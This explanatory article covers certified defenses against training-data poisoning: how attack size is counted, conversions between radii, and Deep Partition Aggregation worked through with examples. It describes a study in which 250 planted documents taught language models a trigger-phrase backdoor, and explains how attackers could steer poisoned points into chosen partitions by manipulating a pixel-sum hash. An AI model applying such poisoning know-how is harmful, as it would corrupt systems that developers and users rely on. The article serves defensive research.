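# Insertions, deletions, modifications and label flips: how certified defenses against data poisoning measure an attack

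## What does a poisoning certificate promise?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. For a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, this data is a collection of points, each pairing features that describe an item with a label that gives the item's class. A learning algorithm turns the points into a classifier, which then predicts labels for new items, called test inputs. Someone who can alter the training points can alter those predictions without any access to the classifier.

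Developers gather much of their training data from users or from the public web, so attackers can often tamper with it. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) observe that creating a user account may be enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included planted documents, in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. With 100 documents the attack failed. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned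 documents and hardly at all on their share of the data, which is a reason to want guarantees stated as a number of points.

Attackers have different goals. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which lower a model's performance in general, from targeted attacks, which cause errors on specific inputs, and backdoor attacks, which cause errors only where a hidden pattern appears. As an example of a targeted attack, *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) describes a loan applicant who poisons the data so that the model approves their loan.

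Designers evaluate most defenses with experiments against known attacks. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) describes the result as a cat-and-mouse game, because stronger attacks often break such defenses later. A certified defense relies on a proof instead, which requires a precise definition of what the attacker may do.

### Four elementary changes

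A spam filter makes a convenient small case. Take five training emails, each with a single feature, the number of links it contains:

A = (1, genuine), B = (2, genuine), C = (4, genuine), D = (7, spam), E = (9, spam).

Suppose the learning algorithm is the nearest-neighbor rule, which gives a new email the label of the training email with the closest link count. A new email with five links is closest to C, so the filter lets it through as genuine. An attacker who wants the filter to block it has four options.

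| Change | What the attacker does | Prediction for five links |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | genuine |
| Insertion | Adds a sixth point, (5, spam) | spam |
| Deletion | Removes C, so that D is closest | spam |
| Modification | Replaces C by (0, genuine), so that D is closest | spam |
| Label flip | Turns C into (4, spam) | spam |

A modification replaces one training point with another that has new features, a new label or both. A label flip is a modification that changes only the label. It has its own name because many attackers can change labels but nothing else. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) describes such attackers: email users who flag legitimate mail as spam, and spam as innocuous, to get a particular message past the filter.

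The four changes require different kinds of access. Anyone who can post a review or send an email can insert a point. Changing a record that someone else has already stored is harder, and Steinhardt and colleagues exclude it from their attack model because the attacker would first have to compromise the system.

### Certificate, radius and certified accuracy

Write g(D, x) for the label that the whole procedure, training included, gives to test input x when the training set is D. Let d(D, D′) be some distance between two datasets. A certificate of size r for x is a proof that

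g(D′, x) = g(D, x) for every dataset D′ with d(D, D′) ≤ r.

The datasets within distance r of D form a ball around D. The certificate covers all of them, including those that no attacker has thought of. There are too many to check one by one, even for an attacker who can only change labels. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images in ten classes, and there are about 6 × 10⁵⁰ ways to give exactly ten of them a wrong label.

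The certified radius of x is the largest r for which the certificate holds, and it differs from input to input. In most methods it is a lower bound on the true limit, because the prediction may survive attacks larger than r. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, however, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) reserve "certified radius" for the true limit and call a proven lower bound a "point-wise certificate".

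A certificate guarantees that the prediction is constant, but not that it is right. As Elan Rosenfeld, the first author of the label-flipping paper, says in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020), "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways". A certificate can still be useful for a loan or parole decision, because it rules out that somebody changed the outcome by tampering with the data within the radius.

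Certified accuracy at r combines the two properties to describe a whole classifier. It is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least r. At r = 0 it equals ordinary accuracy, and it never rises as r grows. The median certified radius is the attack size at which certified accuracy is 50%. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) reports both accuracy and median certified radius for several versions of its defense. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, one version has an accuracy of 70.16% without any attack and a median of 9. Another has no median because its accuracy without any attack is only 44.52%, which is already below 50%.

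Papers also differ in which inputs they take the median over. Levine and Feizi use all test inputs, whereas Mohgaonkar and colleagues use only the correctly classified ones. Suppose a classifier gets 60 of 100 inputs right. The first median is the attack size at which 50 of those 60 predictions are still guaranteed, and the second is the size at which 30 are. The second can be much larger for the same classifier.

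Certified accuracy also makes an assumption that favors the attacker. Levine and Feizi let the attacker use the whole budget separately on each test input, and Rosenfeld and colleagues likewise assume an adversary who targets each test point individually. A real attacker has to choose one poisoned dataset for all of them. In the five-email example, the test set might be a genuine email with no links and a spam message with ten. The nearest-neighbor rule classifies both correctly, using A for the first and E for the second. Flipping A's label breaks the first prediction and flipping E's breaks the second, so neither is certified against one flip, and certified accuracy at one flip is zero. But no single flip breaks both, so at least half of the predictions stay correct whichever label the attacker flips.

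Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) measured this gap in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* by computing the worst shared attack on an entire test set. In one experiment, on 10,000 test inputs from a bank's records, the attacker could insert or delete one training record. The individual certificates guaranteed that 9,599 predictions would stay the same, while the worst shared attack left at least 9,718 unchanged. When the attacker could insert or delete five records, the two figures were 4,686 and 4,930. Certified accuracy is therefore a safe underestimate of accuracy under a single poisoned dataset, and in these experiments the gap was moderate. The gap offers no extra protection to someone who cares about one particular prediction, because an attacker can use every allowed change against that prediction.

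### Why voting makes certificates possible

It is hard to trace how one altered training point affects a neural network, and voting defenses avoid having to. The defender trains many classifiers, called base classifiers, on different parts or random samples of the training data, then predicts the class with the most votes. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) calls this the most popular strategy for provable robustness to poisoning. If training is reproducible, a base classifier whose own training data has not changed casts the same vote as before. The proof can then assume that the attacker fully controls the votes of all the other base classifiers, and still show that the prediction stays the same if the margin is wide enough.

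The arithmetic is short. Let the winning class lead the runner-up by m votes, and let one unit of distance reach at most s votes. An attack of size r then reaches at most s·r votes. The most damaging thing that can happen to a vote is that it moves from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. Ties aside, the prediction stands as long as

2·s·r < m.

Suppose 100 base classifiers give 64 votes to one class and 20 to the next, a lead of 44. Each changed vote can cut the lead by two. If a unit of distance can change at most one vote, the certified radius is 21, because 21 changed votes cut the lead by at most 42. If a unit can change two votes, the same vote counts give a radius of 10. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states a theorem of this form that lets the user specify both the distance and the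 number of votes per unit of distance.

In the email example, suppose the defender splits the emails into three groups, {A, D}, {B, E} and {C}, and applies the nearest-neighbor rule within each. For a new email with no links, all three groups vote "genuine". Flipping A's label changes the first group's vote, but "genuine" still wins 2–1. The attacker must flip both A's and B's labels to change the outcome. The certified radius is therefore one label flip, whereas the same rule on the undivided data had a radius of zero.

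When the data is split into disjoint parts, adding base classifiers leaves fewer points to train each one, so the individual votes get worse. This happened on CIFAR-10, where Levine and Feizi's version with 50 base classifiers had a median of 9 and the version with 1,000 had no median. But a small ensemble also limits the guarantee, because k base classifiers can't support a radius above k/2 by this argument.

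The cap comes from assuming that one label flip is enough to change a vote, and a proof that uses more information can exceed it. Mohgaonkar and colleagues chose base classifiers for which they could bound how many flips it takes to change each vote, namely a kernel method equivalent to infinitely wide neural networks. On CIFAR-10 they certified a median of 219 label flips with just 10 base classifiers, whereas the one-flip assumption would have limited them to 5. A small certified radius may therefore mean that the classifier is fragile or only that the proof is conservative, and the radius alone is not enough to tell which.

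### One prediction or the average

An older kind of guarantee concerns accuracy over a whole population of test inputs. In the standard example, from Steinhardt and colleagues, the attacker sees n clean points and adds εn poisoned ones without changing the originals. The defender discards outliers and trains on the remaining points. Their result is an approximate upper bound on the average test loss that any such attack can cause.

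With 30% poisoned data added, the certificates guaranteed test error below 7% on MNIST-1-7, the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, and below 10% on Dogfish, the task of telling dogs from fish in photographs. For MNIST-1-7, 30% means about 3,900 points added to the original 13,007. None of the attacks tested pushed error above 4% on either task. These figures assume an idealized defender who knows the true center of each class. When the defender had to estimate the centers from the poisoned data, an attack that also added 30% drove error on MNIST-1-7 to 40%.

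The bound assumes that training and test data are similar enough and that removing outliers does little harm to the clean data. Computing it also requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using it to compare defenses at the design stage rather than as a guarantee for a deployed system.

Even when a 7% bound holds, it doesn't specify which inputs make up the 7%, so an attacker who cares about one loan application can try to place it among them. A certificate for that application rules this out and needs no assumption about where the data came from, but the certified decision may be wrong. Certified accuracy is the percentage of inputs in a labeled test set whose decisions are both certified and correct. It summarizes individual certificates for that test set, and using it to predict results on new inputs again requires assuming that they resemble the old ones.

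### What "robust to 10 poisoned points" leaves out

The definition of a certificate leaves the distance d almost entirely open, and the same filter can have a different certified radius depending on which distance is chosen. In the five-email example, suppose the nearest-neighbor rule again uses all five emails, and the test email has no links. If the distance counts only deletions, the certified radius is 2, because after A and B are deleted the closest email is C, which is also labeled "genuine". The decision changes only after a third deletion, when D becomes the closest. If the distance counts label flips, the radius is 0, because flipping A's label is enough to change the decision. The radius is also 0 if the distance counts insertions, because inserting (0, spam) is enough.

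Published certificates differ in the same way. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' work, a radius of 10 covers ten changed labels, but no changes to features and no added or removed points. Rose and Oprea let the attacker replace points, within stated limits on how far features and labels can move, but not insert or delete them. Their attacker may also alter the test input, which most other certificates hold fixed. Jia and colleagues count the fewest insertions, deletions and modifications needed to turn one dataset into the other, so a radius of 10 covers any mix of ten such changes. Levine and Feizi count the points that appear in only one of the two datasets. Their radius of 10 covers ten inserted or ten deleted images, but not ten edited ones, because each edit counts as a deletion plus an insertion.

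## How do the different ways of counting changes convert into one another?

Most of these distances depend on two numbers, the number i of points that occur only in the poisoned dataset D′ and the number d of points that occur only in the clean dataset D. If the datasets have c points in common, then |D| = c + d and |D′| = c + i.

The distance that Levine and Feizi use, called the symmetric difference, counts both kinds:

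symmetric difference = i + d.

It suits partition aggregation because one inserted or deleted point lands in a single part of the data. Jia and colleagues write the edit count as max(|D|, |D′|) − |D ∩ D′|. Substituting the sizes gives max(c + d, c + i) − c, so

edit count = max(i, d).

The least number of insertions, deletions and modifications that turns D into D′ is max(i, d), where d is the number of points that must be removed from D and i is the number that must be added. An insertion adds one point, a deletion removes one, and a modification does both, so no shorter sequence can make all the changes. Modifying unwanted points into missing ones until either kind runs out, then inserting or deleting the rest, takes exactly max(i, d) steps.

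Since max(i, d) ≤ i + d ≤ 2·max(i, d),

edit count ≤ symmetric difference ≤ 2 × edit count.

The two distances are equal when i or d is zero, which means that the attacker only inserted points or only deleted them. The symmetric difference is twice the edit count when i = d, which means that the datasets have the same size and modifications alone explain the change. In between, the exact relation is

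symmetric difference = 2 × edit count − difference in size.

Both distances are symmetric in D and D′, so measuring from the clean data gives the same number as measuring from the data the defender holds.

The replacement count is defined only for datasets of equal size. It equals the edit count if the order of the points doesn't matter, but it can be larger if order does matter, because swapping two points changes two positions without changing which points the dataset contains. A label flip, like any other modification, normally adds one to the edit count and two to the symmetric difference.

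The table applies these formulas to the five training emails, where C is the genuine email with four links, and then to a larger attack on the 60,000 MNIST images. A dash means that changes of that kind alone can't produce the poisoned dataset.

| Change | i | d | Symmetric difference | Edit count | Replacement count | Label flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert (5, spam) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
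| Delete C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Replace C by (0, genuine) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Turn C into (4, spam) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delete C and insert (5, spam) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Replace C by (0, genuine) and insert (5, spam) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | – | – |
| MNIST: modify 300 images, insert 200, delete 50 | 500 | 350 | 850 | 500 | – | – |

The MNIST attacker makes 550 changes, but the edit count is only 500, because each of the 50 deletions can be paired with an insertion and counted as one modification. The poisoned dataset has 60,150 images, 150 more than the clean one, so the exact relation gives 2 × 500 − 150 = 850.

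### From one radius to another

A certificate with symmetric-difference radius ρ covers m modifications together with p other insertions or deletions whenever 2m + p ≤ ρ. It therefore covers ρ insertions or ρ deletions, but only ρ/2 arbitrary modifications, rounded down. Levine and Feizi's median radius of 9 on CIFAR-10 covers nine inserted images, or four modified images and one inserted image. On MNIST, they certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions, and therefore against at least 250 modifications.

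A certificate with edit-count radius r also covers every dataset within symmetric difference r, because the edit count is never larger than the symmetric difference. It does not cover every dataset within symmetric difference 2r, since r + 1 insertions already exceed the edit-count radius.

These rules give the radius that follows automatically from each kind of proof:

| Proved radius | Symmetric difference | Edit count | Replacement count | Label flips |
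|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric difference ρ | ρ | ⌊ρ/2⌋ | ⌊ρ/2⌋ | ⌊ρ/2⌋ |
| Edit count r | r | r | r | r |
| Replacement count r | 0 | 0 | r | r |
| Label flips f | 0 | 0 | 0 | f |

The zeros matter most in practice. A replacement-count radius of 1,000 doesn't cover even one insertion or deletion, because either would change the size of the dataset. The classifier may well withstand insertions and deletions, but guaranteeing this requires a separate proof.

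Converting back and forth also loses information. A symmetric-difference radius of 10 guarantees an edit-count radius of 5, but converting that 5 back guarantees a symmetric-difference radius of only 5. It is better to keep the original radius and the name of the distance used to measure it.

The factor of two can make it unclear which defense is better. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) compares partition aggregation with bagging and a closely related random-sampling defense on CIFAR-10. At an attack size of 10, partition aggregation certifies more than 46% of test images correctly, and the other two certify less than 40%. At 20, the figures are about 34% and less than 25%. Partition aggregation is therefore ahead when the attacker inserts ten images. If the attacker modifies ten images instead, the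 symmetric difference is 20, and partition aggregation's guarantee falls to about 34%. Jia and colleagues' certificate for bagging still counts ten changes, so its figure remains somewhere below 40%, which could be higher or lower than 34%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the bagging papers use a somewhat more general threat model, but defend the comparison because insertions are supposedly the most practical threat.

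### Sets and multisets

The formulas don't specify how to treat a point that occurs more than once. Levine and Feizi define the training data as a set, in which a point is either present or absent, so adding an exact duplicate gives a distance of zero. Wang and colleagues use a multiset, which also records the number of copies of each point, so a duplicate counts as one insertion. Applying the formulas to multisets requires counting copies. For example, a point that occurs twice in D and five times in D′ adds three to i.

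Adding a duplicate can change a prediction, even though the training dataset stays the same when treated as a set. Suppose the spam filter takes a vote among the three training emails nearest to a new email with six links. These are the spam email with seven links, the genuine one with four and the spam one with nine, so the filter predicts "spam". If the attacker adds an exact copy of the genuine email with four links, the copy displaces the email with nine links and the vote becomes 2–1 for "genuine".

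A guarantee based on sets is therefore only valid for a procedure that ignores duplicates. If the defender removes duplicates before training, the guarantee is slightly stronger than one based on multisets. The distance between two datasets as sets is never larger than their distance as multisets, so a radius of 9 still covers any nine insertions, as well as any number of duplicates. Converting between the two distances needs care when a modification creates a duplicate. Turning one training email into an exact copy of another leaves the number of records unchanged but reduces the number of distinct points by one, so the symmetric difference is 1 for sets and 2 for multisets.

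How a defense assigns copies of a point also affects how many votes they can change. In Levine and Feizi's method, the content of a point determines its part of the data, so a thousand copies of one image all go to the same part and can change only one vote. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, assign the first, second and third copies of a point separately, because frequent points would otherwise make the parts uneven and undermine the statistical argument for the base classifiers' accuracy. As a result, each further copy can change another vote.

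### Adding and replacing in robust statistics

Statisticians faced the choice between adding and replacing data long before certified defenses existed. It arises in defining the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad data that can drive an estimate to infinity. Donoho and Huber introduced the finite-sample version in 1983, and later authors cite them for both conventions. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) adds arbitrary values to a sample of good observations, while *Breakdown and Groups* alters at most k of the n observations. A similar choice appears in differential privacy, where neighboring datasets differ by one added record in some definitions and by one replaced record in others.

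If k is the smallest number of bad points that suffices for a sample of N, the two versions are

addition breakdown point = k/(N + k), replacement breakdown point = k/N.

An attacker can make the median of the five link counts 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9 enormous by replacing three of them with enormous numbers, but not by replacing two. An attacker who can only add numbers needs to add five, because with four additions the median of the nine values is only 9. In general, making the median of N observations enormous takes N additions but only ⌊(N + 1)/2⌋ replacements (Serfling, 2009, *Inequalities Relating Addition and Replacement Type Finite Sample Breakdown Points*). For 1,001 observations, that means 1,001 additions or 501 replacements.

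As fractions, these are 50% and about 50.05%. Serfling proves that, when the required number of bad points depends only on the sample size, the two breakdown points approach the same limit as the sample grows. He says this excuses authors who inadvertently compare one estimator's addition breakdown point with another's replacement breakdown point. The same excuse doesn't apply to certified radii. The fractions agree because their denominators differ, but a radius is a plain count, with no denominator to offset the difference.

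For the median, the two attacks happen to be almost the same size in symmetric difference, 1,001 for the additions and 1,002 for the replacements. The ratio of additions to replacements depends on the estimator. If both breakdown points tend to L, the attacker needs about L·N replacements or L/(1 − L)·N additions, which is 1/(1 − L) additions per replacement. The Hodges–Lehmann estimator, which takes the median of all pairwise averages, has a limit of about 0.293, so breaking it takes about 1.41 times as many additions as replacements.

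At a given fraction, replacing data is at least as strong an attack as adding it. *Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data* (2017) explains that adding bad data is like replacing a portion that looks exactly like the rest, whereas an attacker who replaces data can choose which portion to remove. For some M-estimators, which minimize a total penalty over the data, this choice keeps the replacement breakdown point below the addition breakdown point even in the limit. Even so, Zuo (2001) observes in *Some quantitative relationships between two types of finite sample breakdown point* that authors often choose only the version that is convenient to derive.

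### Malicious and nasty noise

Learning theory has a similar pair of attackers. Under malicious noise at rate η, each training example is independently selected with probability η, and the adversary may replace the selected examples with anything. Under nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole sample first and chooses which examples to corrupt, again about a fraction η. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the malicious adversary as roughly one that can add examples but not remove them, because the good examples that disappear are chosen at random, while the nasty adversary can do both.

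Whether removal helps the attacker depends on what the learner has to achieve. With unlimited computing time, a learner can reach an error proportional to η under both kinds of noise, though the best constants differ. For rules that make no random choices, the lowest achievable error is η/(1 − η) under malicious noise and 2η under nasty noise, or about 11% and 20% when η is 10%.

Blanc and colleagues prove that when an algorithm must work for every distribution of inputs, any class of functions that can be learned efficiently (in polynomial time) under malicious noise can also be learned efficiently under nasty noise at the same noise rate, with some additional error. This is because removing examples amounts to changing the distribution, and the algorithm already has to handle any distribution.

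If the distribution is fixed, the gap can be arbitrarily large. Under the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), for any ratio r there is a learning problem that an efficient algorithm solves under malicious noise at some rate η, while no efficient algorithm reaches 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r. The construction hides a key in the training labels. An adversary who can only add examples can contradict a bit of the key, but the learner can detect the contradiction and treat the bit as unreliable. An adversary who can also remove examples can flip the bit in a way the learner cannot detect. Because the key contains few ones, flipping them all to zero takes few changes, and it destroys all the information. Blanc and colleagues call the problem artificial, and it concerns average accuracy rather than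 a guarantee for one input, but it shows that no fixed conversion factor between adding and replacing examples holds for every learner.

A factor of two appears again for algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, meaning that adding the same input twice, with opposite labels, doesn't change their output. Any such algorithm that tolerates malicious noise at rate η can be converted into one that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2, and under the same cryptographic assumption this factor can't be improved. To imitate one flipped label, the adversary has to add two examples, one to cancel the original and one to replace it.

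The same trick applies to certificates. Suppose a two-class learner ignores contradictory pairs, and a proof covers only r insertions. Deleting a point has the same effect as inserting that point with the opposite label, so the proof also covers r deletions, or ⌊r/2⌋ modifications. For this kind of learner, an insertion-only radius is therefore also a symmetric-difference radius of the same size.

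### Five attackers with one budget

Gao and colleagues study attacks on a single test input and use multisets to define five attackers, each with a budget of b. In terms of i and d, the adding attacker has i ≤ b and d = 0, the removing attacker has d ≤ b and i = 0, and the replacing attacker has i = d ≤ b. A fourth attacker flips up to b labels. The fifth, called "adding-or-removing", may remove up to b points and then add up to b, so i ≤ b and d ≤ b. Despite its name, this attacker's budget is an edit count and not a symmetric difference, since with b = 10 it may remove ten points and add ten others.

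Gao and colleagues prove a separation between budget sizes. If b grows more slowly than the number of training points m, every class of classifiers that is learnable without an attack remains learnable with certificates, even against the attacker who adds or removes points. If b is a constant share of m, however small, there are distributions on which an attacker who only flips labels can make any algorithm that learns linear classifiers in the absence of attacks misclassify almost every targeted input. They do not prove that one type of attacker is strictly stronger than another.

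Results of this kind hide factors of two. The proof of the positive result splits the data into parts and takes a majority vote. With a million points and a budget of 1,000, the simplest version uses about 32,000 parts of about 32 points each, so 1,000 replacements affect about 3% of the parts. This version assumes that points keep their positions. If the attacker can reorder the data, points are instead assigned to parts by a hash of their content, so replacing one point can change two parts. The proof still counts b affected parts for b replacements, although there can be 2b. The theorem still holds, because it requires only that the affected share shrink toward zero, but a certified radius computed this way for replacements would have to be halved.

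*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) contains a similar slip. It conjectures that if a task takes at least n clean points to learn, no defense can tolerate more than a constant times N/n poisoned points among N. It defines attack size as the symmetric difference, but one of its theorems gives the expected attack size for making a sample from one distribution look like a sample from another as δN, where δ measures how far apart the distributions are on a scale from 0 to 1. If the distributions don't overlap, δ is 1 and the attacker has to replace all N points. That takes N edits, but the symmetric difference is 2N. The conjecture is unaffected because it allows for any constant factor.

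Gao and colleagues measured how much each type of change achieves against a classifier that labels the 10,000 MNIST test images by a vote among the K nearest of the 60,000 training images. As with the votes of base classifiers, overturning a correct prediction takes replacements equal to half the correct label's lead, rounded up. The number of changes needed grew almost linearly with K for both replacing and adding images. Removing images took far more changes than either, probably because the next-nearest image takes a deleted neighbor's place and often has the same label. Both the symmetric difference and the edit count treat a deletion the same as an insertion, so for this classifier a radius under either distance can greatly understate how many deletions a prediction would survive.

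## Why does one modified point count as two changes under partition aggregation?

Partition aggregation may assign the old and new versions of a modified training point to different parts of the data. The modification then alters two parts and can change two votes, whereas an insertion or deletion alters one part and can change only one vote. The rule that assigns points to parts determines whether the two versions go to different parts, so the same modification can change two votes in one defense but only one in another.

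### Deep Partition Aggregation step by step

Levine and Feizi's method, Deep Partition Aggregation or DPA, works as follows:

1. Fix a number of parts, k, and a hash function h, which is a rule that turns any training point into a whole number.
2. For each training point t, divide h(t) by k. The remainder is the number of the part that t belongs to.
3. Train one base classifier on each part.
4. Let every base classifier vote on the test input, and predict the class with the most votes. If classes tie, the one with the smallest index wins.

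For images, Levine and Feizi use the sum of the pixel values as h. With 50 parts, an image whose pixel values add up to 104,327 belongs to part 27.

The guarantee requires h(t) to depend on t alone. If h(t) also depended on the other points, their number or their order, one insertion could move unmodified points to different partitions.

Training has to keep the parts separate too. The same part must always produce the same classifier, so Levine and Feizi sort the points within each part and fix the random seed. The network code they started from normalized images with constants computed from the whole training set, so one inserted image would have shifted the constants for every base classifier. They corrected this by computing separate constants for each part. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026) describes the same danger for software that infers a program from examples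 of inputs and outputs. If the software collected constants from all the examples, one corrupted example could affect several parts, and the certificate would no longer hold.

Let n_c be the number of votes for the winning class c, and n_c′ the number for another class c′. The certified radius is

ρ = ⌊(n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of (n_c′ + 1[c′ < c])) / 2⌋,

where 1[c′ < c] equals 1 if c′ has a smaller index than c, and 0 otherwise. This term gives an extra vote to any rival that would win a tie.

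The proof starts with any poisoned training set whose symmetric difference from the original contains at most ρ points. A part can differ only if it contains one of these points, and each point belongs to exactly one part, so at most ρ parts differ. The other votes stay the same, so the lead shrinks by at most 2ρ. The formula makes ρ small enough that c still wins, or ties with a rival whose index is larger.

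The argument does not limit how many points change within a part, so the proof also covers an attacker who replaces thousands of points, provided that at most ρ parts change. The symmetric difference matters only because it is an upper bound on the number of changed parts.

### An 8–2 vote among ten parts

Suppose there are ten parts, and eight base classifiers vote for class 0 and two for class 1. Class 0 would win a tie because it has the lower index, so the radius is ⌊(8 − 2)/2⌋ = 3.

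Now suppose the attacker modifies one point in part 3, whose classifier votes for class 0. The new version has a different hash and belongs to part 7, whose classifier also votes for class 0. Part 3's classifier now trains without the old version, and part 7's classifier trains with the new one. The proof has to allow for both votes changing to class 1, which leaves a vote of 6–4. A second modification can do the same to two more parts.

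| Attack | Most parts it can change | Worst possible vote | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8–2 | class 0 |
| One modification | 2 | 6–4 | class 0 |
| One modification and one insertion | 3 | 5–5 | class 0, by the tie rule |
| Three insertions | 3 | 5–5 | class 0, by the tie rule |
| Two modifications | 4 | 4–6 | class 1 |
| Four insertions | 4 | 4–6 | class 1 |

The radius of 3 therefore covers three insertions but only one arbitrary modification, with one change left for an insertion or a deletion.

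If the class with eight votes had the higher index instead, it would lose a tie, and the radius would be ⌊(8 − 3)/2⌋ = 2. That radius covers two insertions, one fewer than before, but still covers one modification.

### How the hash sets the cost

The theorem holds for any hash that depends only on the point. But someone who knows which properties of a point the hash uses can often prove a stronger guarantee.

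Label flips are the simplest case. A flip counts as two in symmetric difference, but the sum of pixel values does not depend on the label. An image with a new label stays in its part, so only one base classifier changes. In the 8–2 example, three label flips can bring the vote to 5–5 at worst, and the prediction survives. With Levine and Feizi's hash, a radius of ρ thus covers any attack with

insertions + deletions + label flips + 2 × other modifications ≤ ρ.

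The general conversion from symmetric difference would guarantee robustness to only ⌊ρ/2⌋ label flips. Levine and Feizi use the same property in SS-DPA, a semi-supervised variant designed only for label flips.

A defender could also assign points by a key the attacker cannot alter, such as a record number the database issues once. Both versions of an edited record would then be in the same part, so each modification could change only one vote. For web pages, the address could be the key, since editing a page's text leaves its address unchanged.

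However, such a key does not turn the radius into an edit-count radius. If an attacker deletes one record and inserts another under a new number, the edit count is 1, but the two records can belong to different parts and change two votes. A key-based certificate limits the number of keys whose record differs, whether because someone added, removed or rewrote it. Using keys also removes the protection against duplicates that a content hash provides, since a thousand copies of one image under a thousand record numbers can affect up to a thousand parts.

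Assigning points to parts by their position in the data fails when the attacker can insert or delete points. Dealing five training emails, A to E, in order into three parts gives {A, D}, {B, E} and {C}. If an attacker inserts an email X between B and C, the parts become {A, C}, {B, D} and {X, E}. All three parts have changed, so all three votes could change. Deleting B instead also changes every part, giving {A, E}, {C} and {D}. Sorting the data first doesn't help, because the attacker can craft a point that belongs in the middle of the sorted list. SS-DPA can use sorted positions because the attacker it defends against changes only labels, which leaves the order of the images fixed.

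| What determines the part | Insertion | Deletion | New features | New label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features and label | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Features only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A key the attacker cannot alter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Position in the data | up to k | up to k | 1 | 1 |

The entries are the largest number of votes that one change can affect among k parts.

### When both versions share a part

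A modification that leaves the point in the same part changes at most one vote, even when parts are assigned by a hash of the features. For example, mirroring an image doesn't change the sum of its pixel values, so a hash of that sum keeps the image in the same part. If q of m modifications leave their points in the same part, the attack changes at most 2m − q parts.

A modification seldom changes only one part by chance. If the new version goes to a random part, the probability that this is the old part is 1/k, which is 10% with ten parts and 0.03% with 3,000. Different modifications can also change the same parts. If there are 1,200 parts and each of 200 modifications removes a point from a random part and adds one to a random part, they change about 340 parts on average, 15% fewer than the maximum of 400. This reduction applies only if the attacker doesn't choose which parts to change.

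A certificate has to cover attackers who deliberately choose which part a modified image moves to. With the pixel sum and 50 parts, raising one pixel value by 1 moves an image to the next part, and raising at most 49 values by 1 can move it to any part. The attacker can therefore move an image from one part that votes for the winner to another that also does. With this hash, a modification changes exactly two parts in the worst case.

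Chen and colleagues state the cost explicitly for hash bagging, their generalization of DPA. When one hash function divides the data into disjoint parts, an attack changes at most

insertions + deletions + 2 × modifications

of them. They call the certificate that they build on this limit tight, on the assumption that the attacker fully controls every classifier whose training data has changed.

Hash bagging can also use several hash functions, each of which divides the data differently. The limit then applies to each division separately. One experiment on bank records used 40 base classifiers, each trained on about 5% of the data, which takes two divisions into 20 parts. One insertion could change two votes, and one modification could change four. The total number of votes had also doubled, so the share of votes at risk was the same as with a single division.

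Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, object to a different conclusion researchers have drawn from the pixel sum, that attackers can easily aim poisoned points at a particular base classifier. They propose a hash that is harder to manipulate, which multiplies each input value by a random weight, adds the products and takes the remainder after division by a large prime p. Two different inputs have the same hash with probability at most 1/p. With two sets of weights and a prime just above 2⁴⁸, the chance of any collision among 1,281,167 training images is about 10⁻¹⁷.

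This hash makes it harder for an attacker to choose which part a point lands in, but it doesn't change the certificate, which already assumes that the attacker can choose perfectly. Even if the weights stay secret, an edited point moves to a different part with probability of about 1 − 1/k, so hiding the rule gains little when the hash depends on the content.

The assumption that every changed part gives the attacker a vote is much more pessimistic. Wang and Feizi tested it by adding a black square to some training images and changing their labels to a target class. DPA still made the attack less successful against 32 to 64 poisoned images with large squares, and against 1,281 to 3,843 with single-pixel squares. These numbers are far larger than the number of parts, so no possible certificate could cover them. One reason is that changing a base classifier's prediction can take more than one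 poisoned image. However, the experiment tested only one simple kind of attack, and a stronger one might need fewer images.

### How large the radii are

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a German collection of 39,209 training photographs of traffic signs in 43 classes. The table gives the median radius over all test images, followed by the number of arbitrary modifications it covers. The last column gives the largest radius any prediction could have with that number of parts.

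| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy without attack | Median, insertions or deletions | Median, modifications | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 | 224 | 600 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 | 254 | 1,500 |
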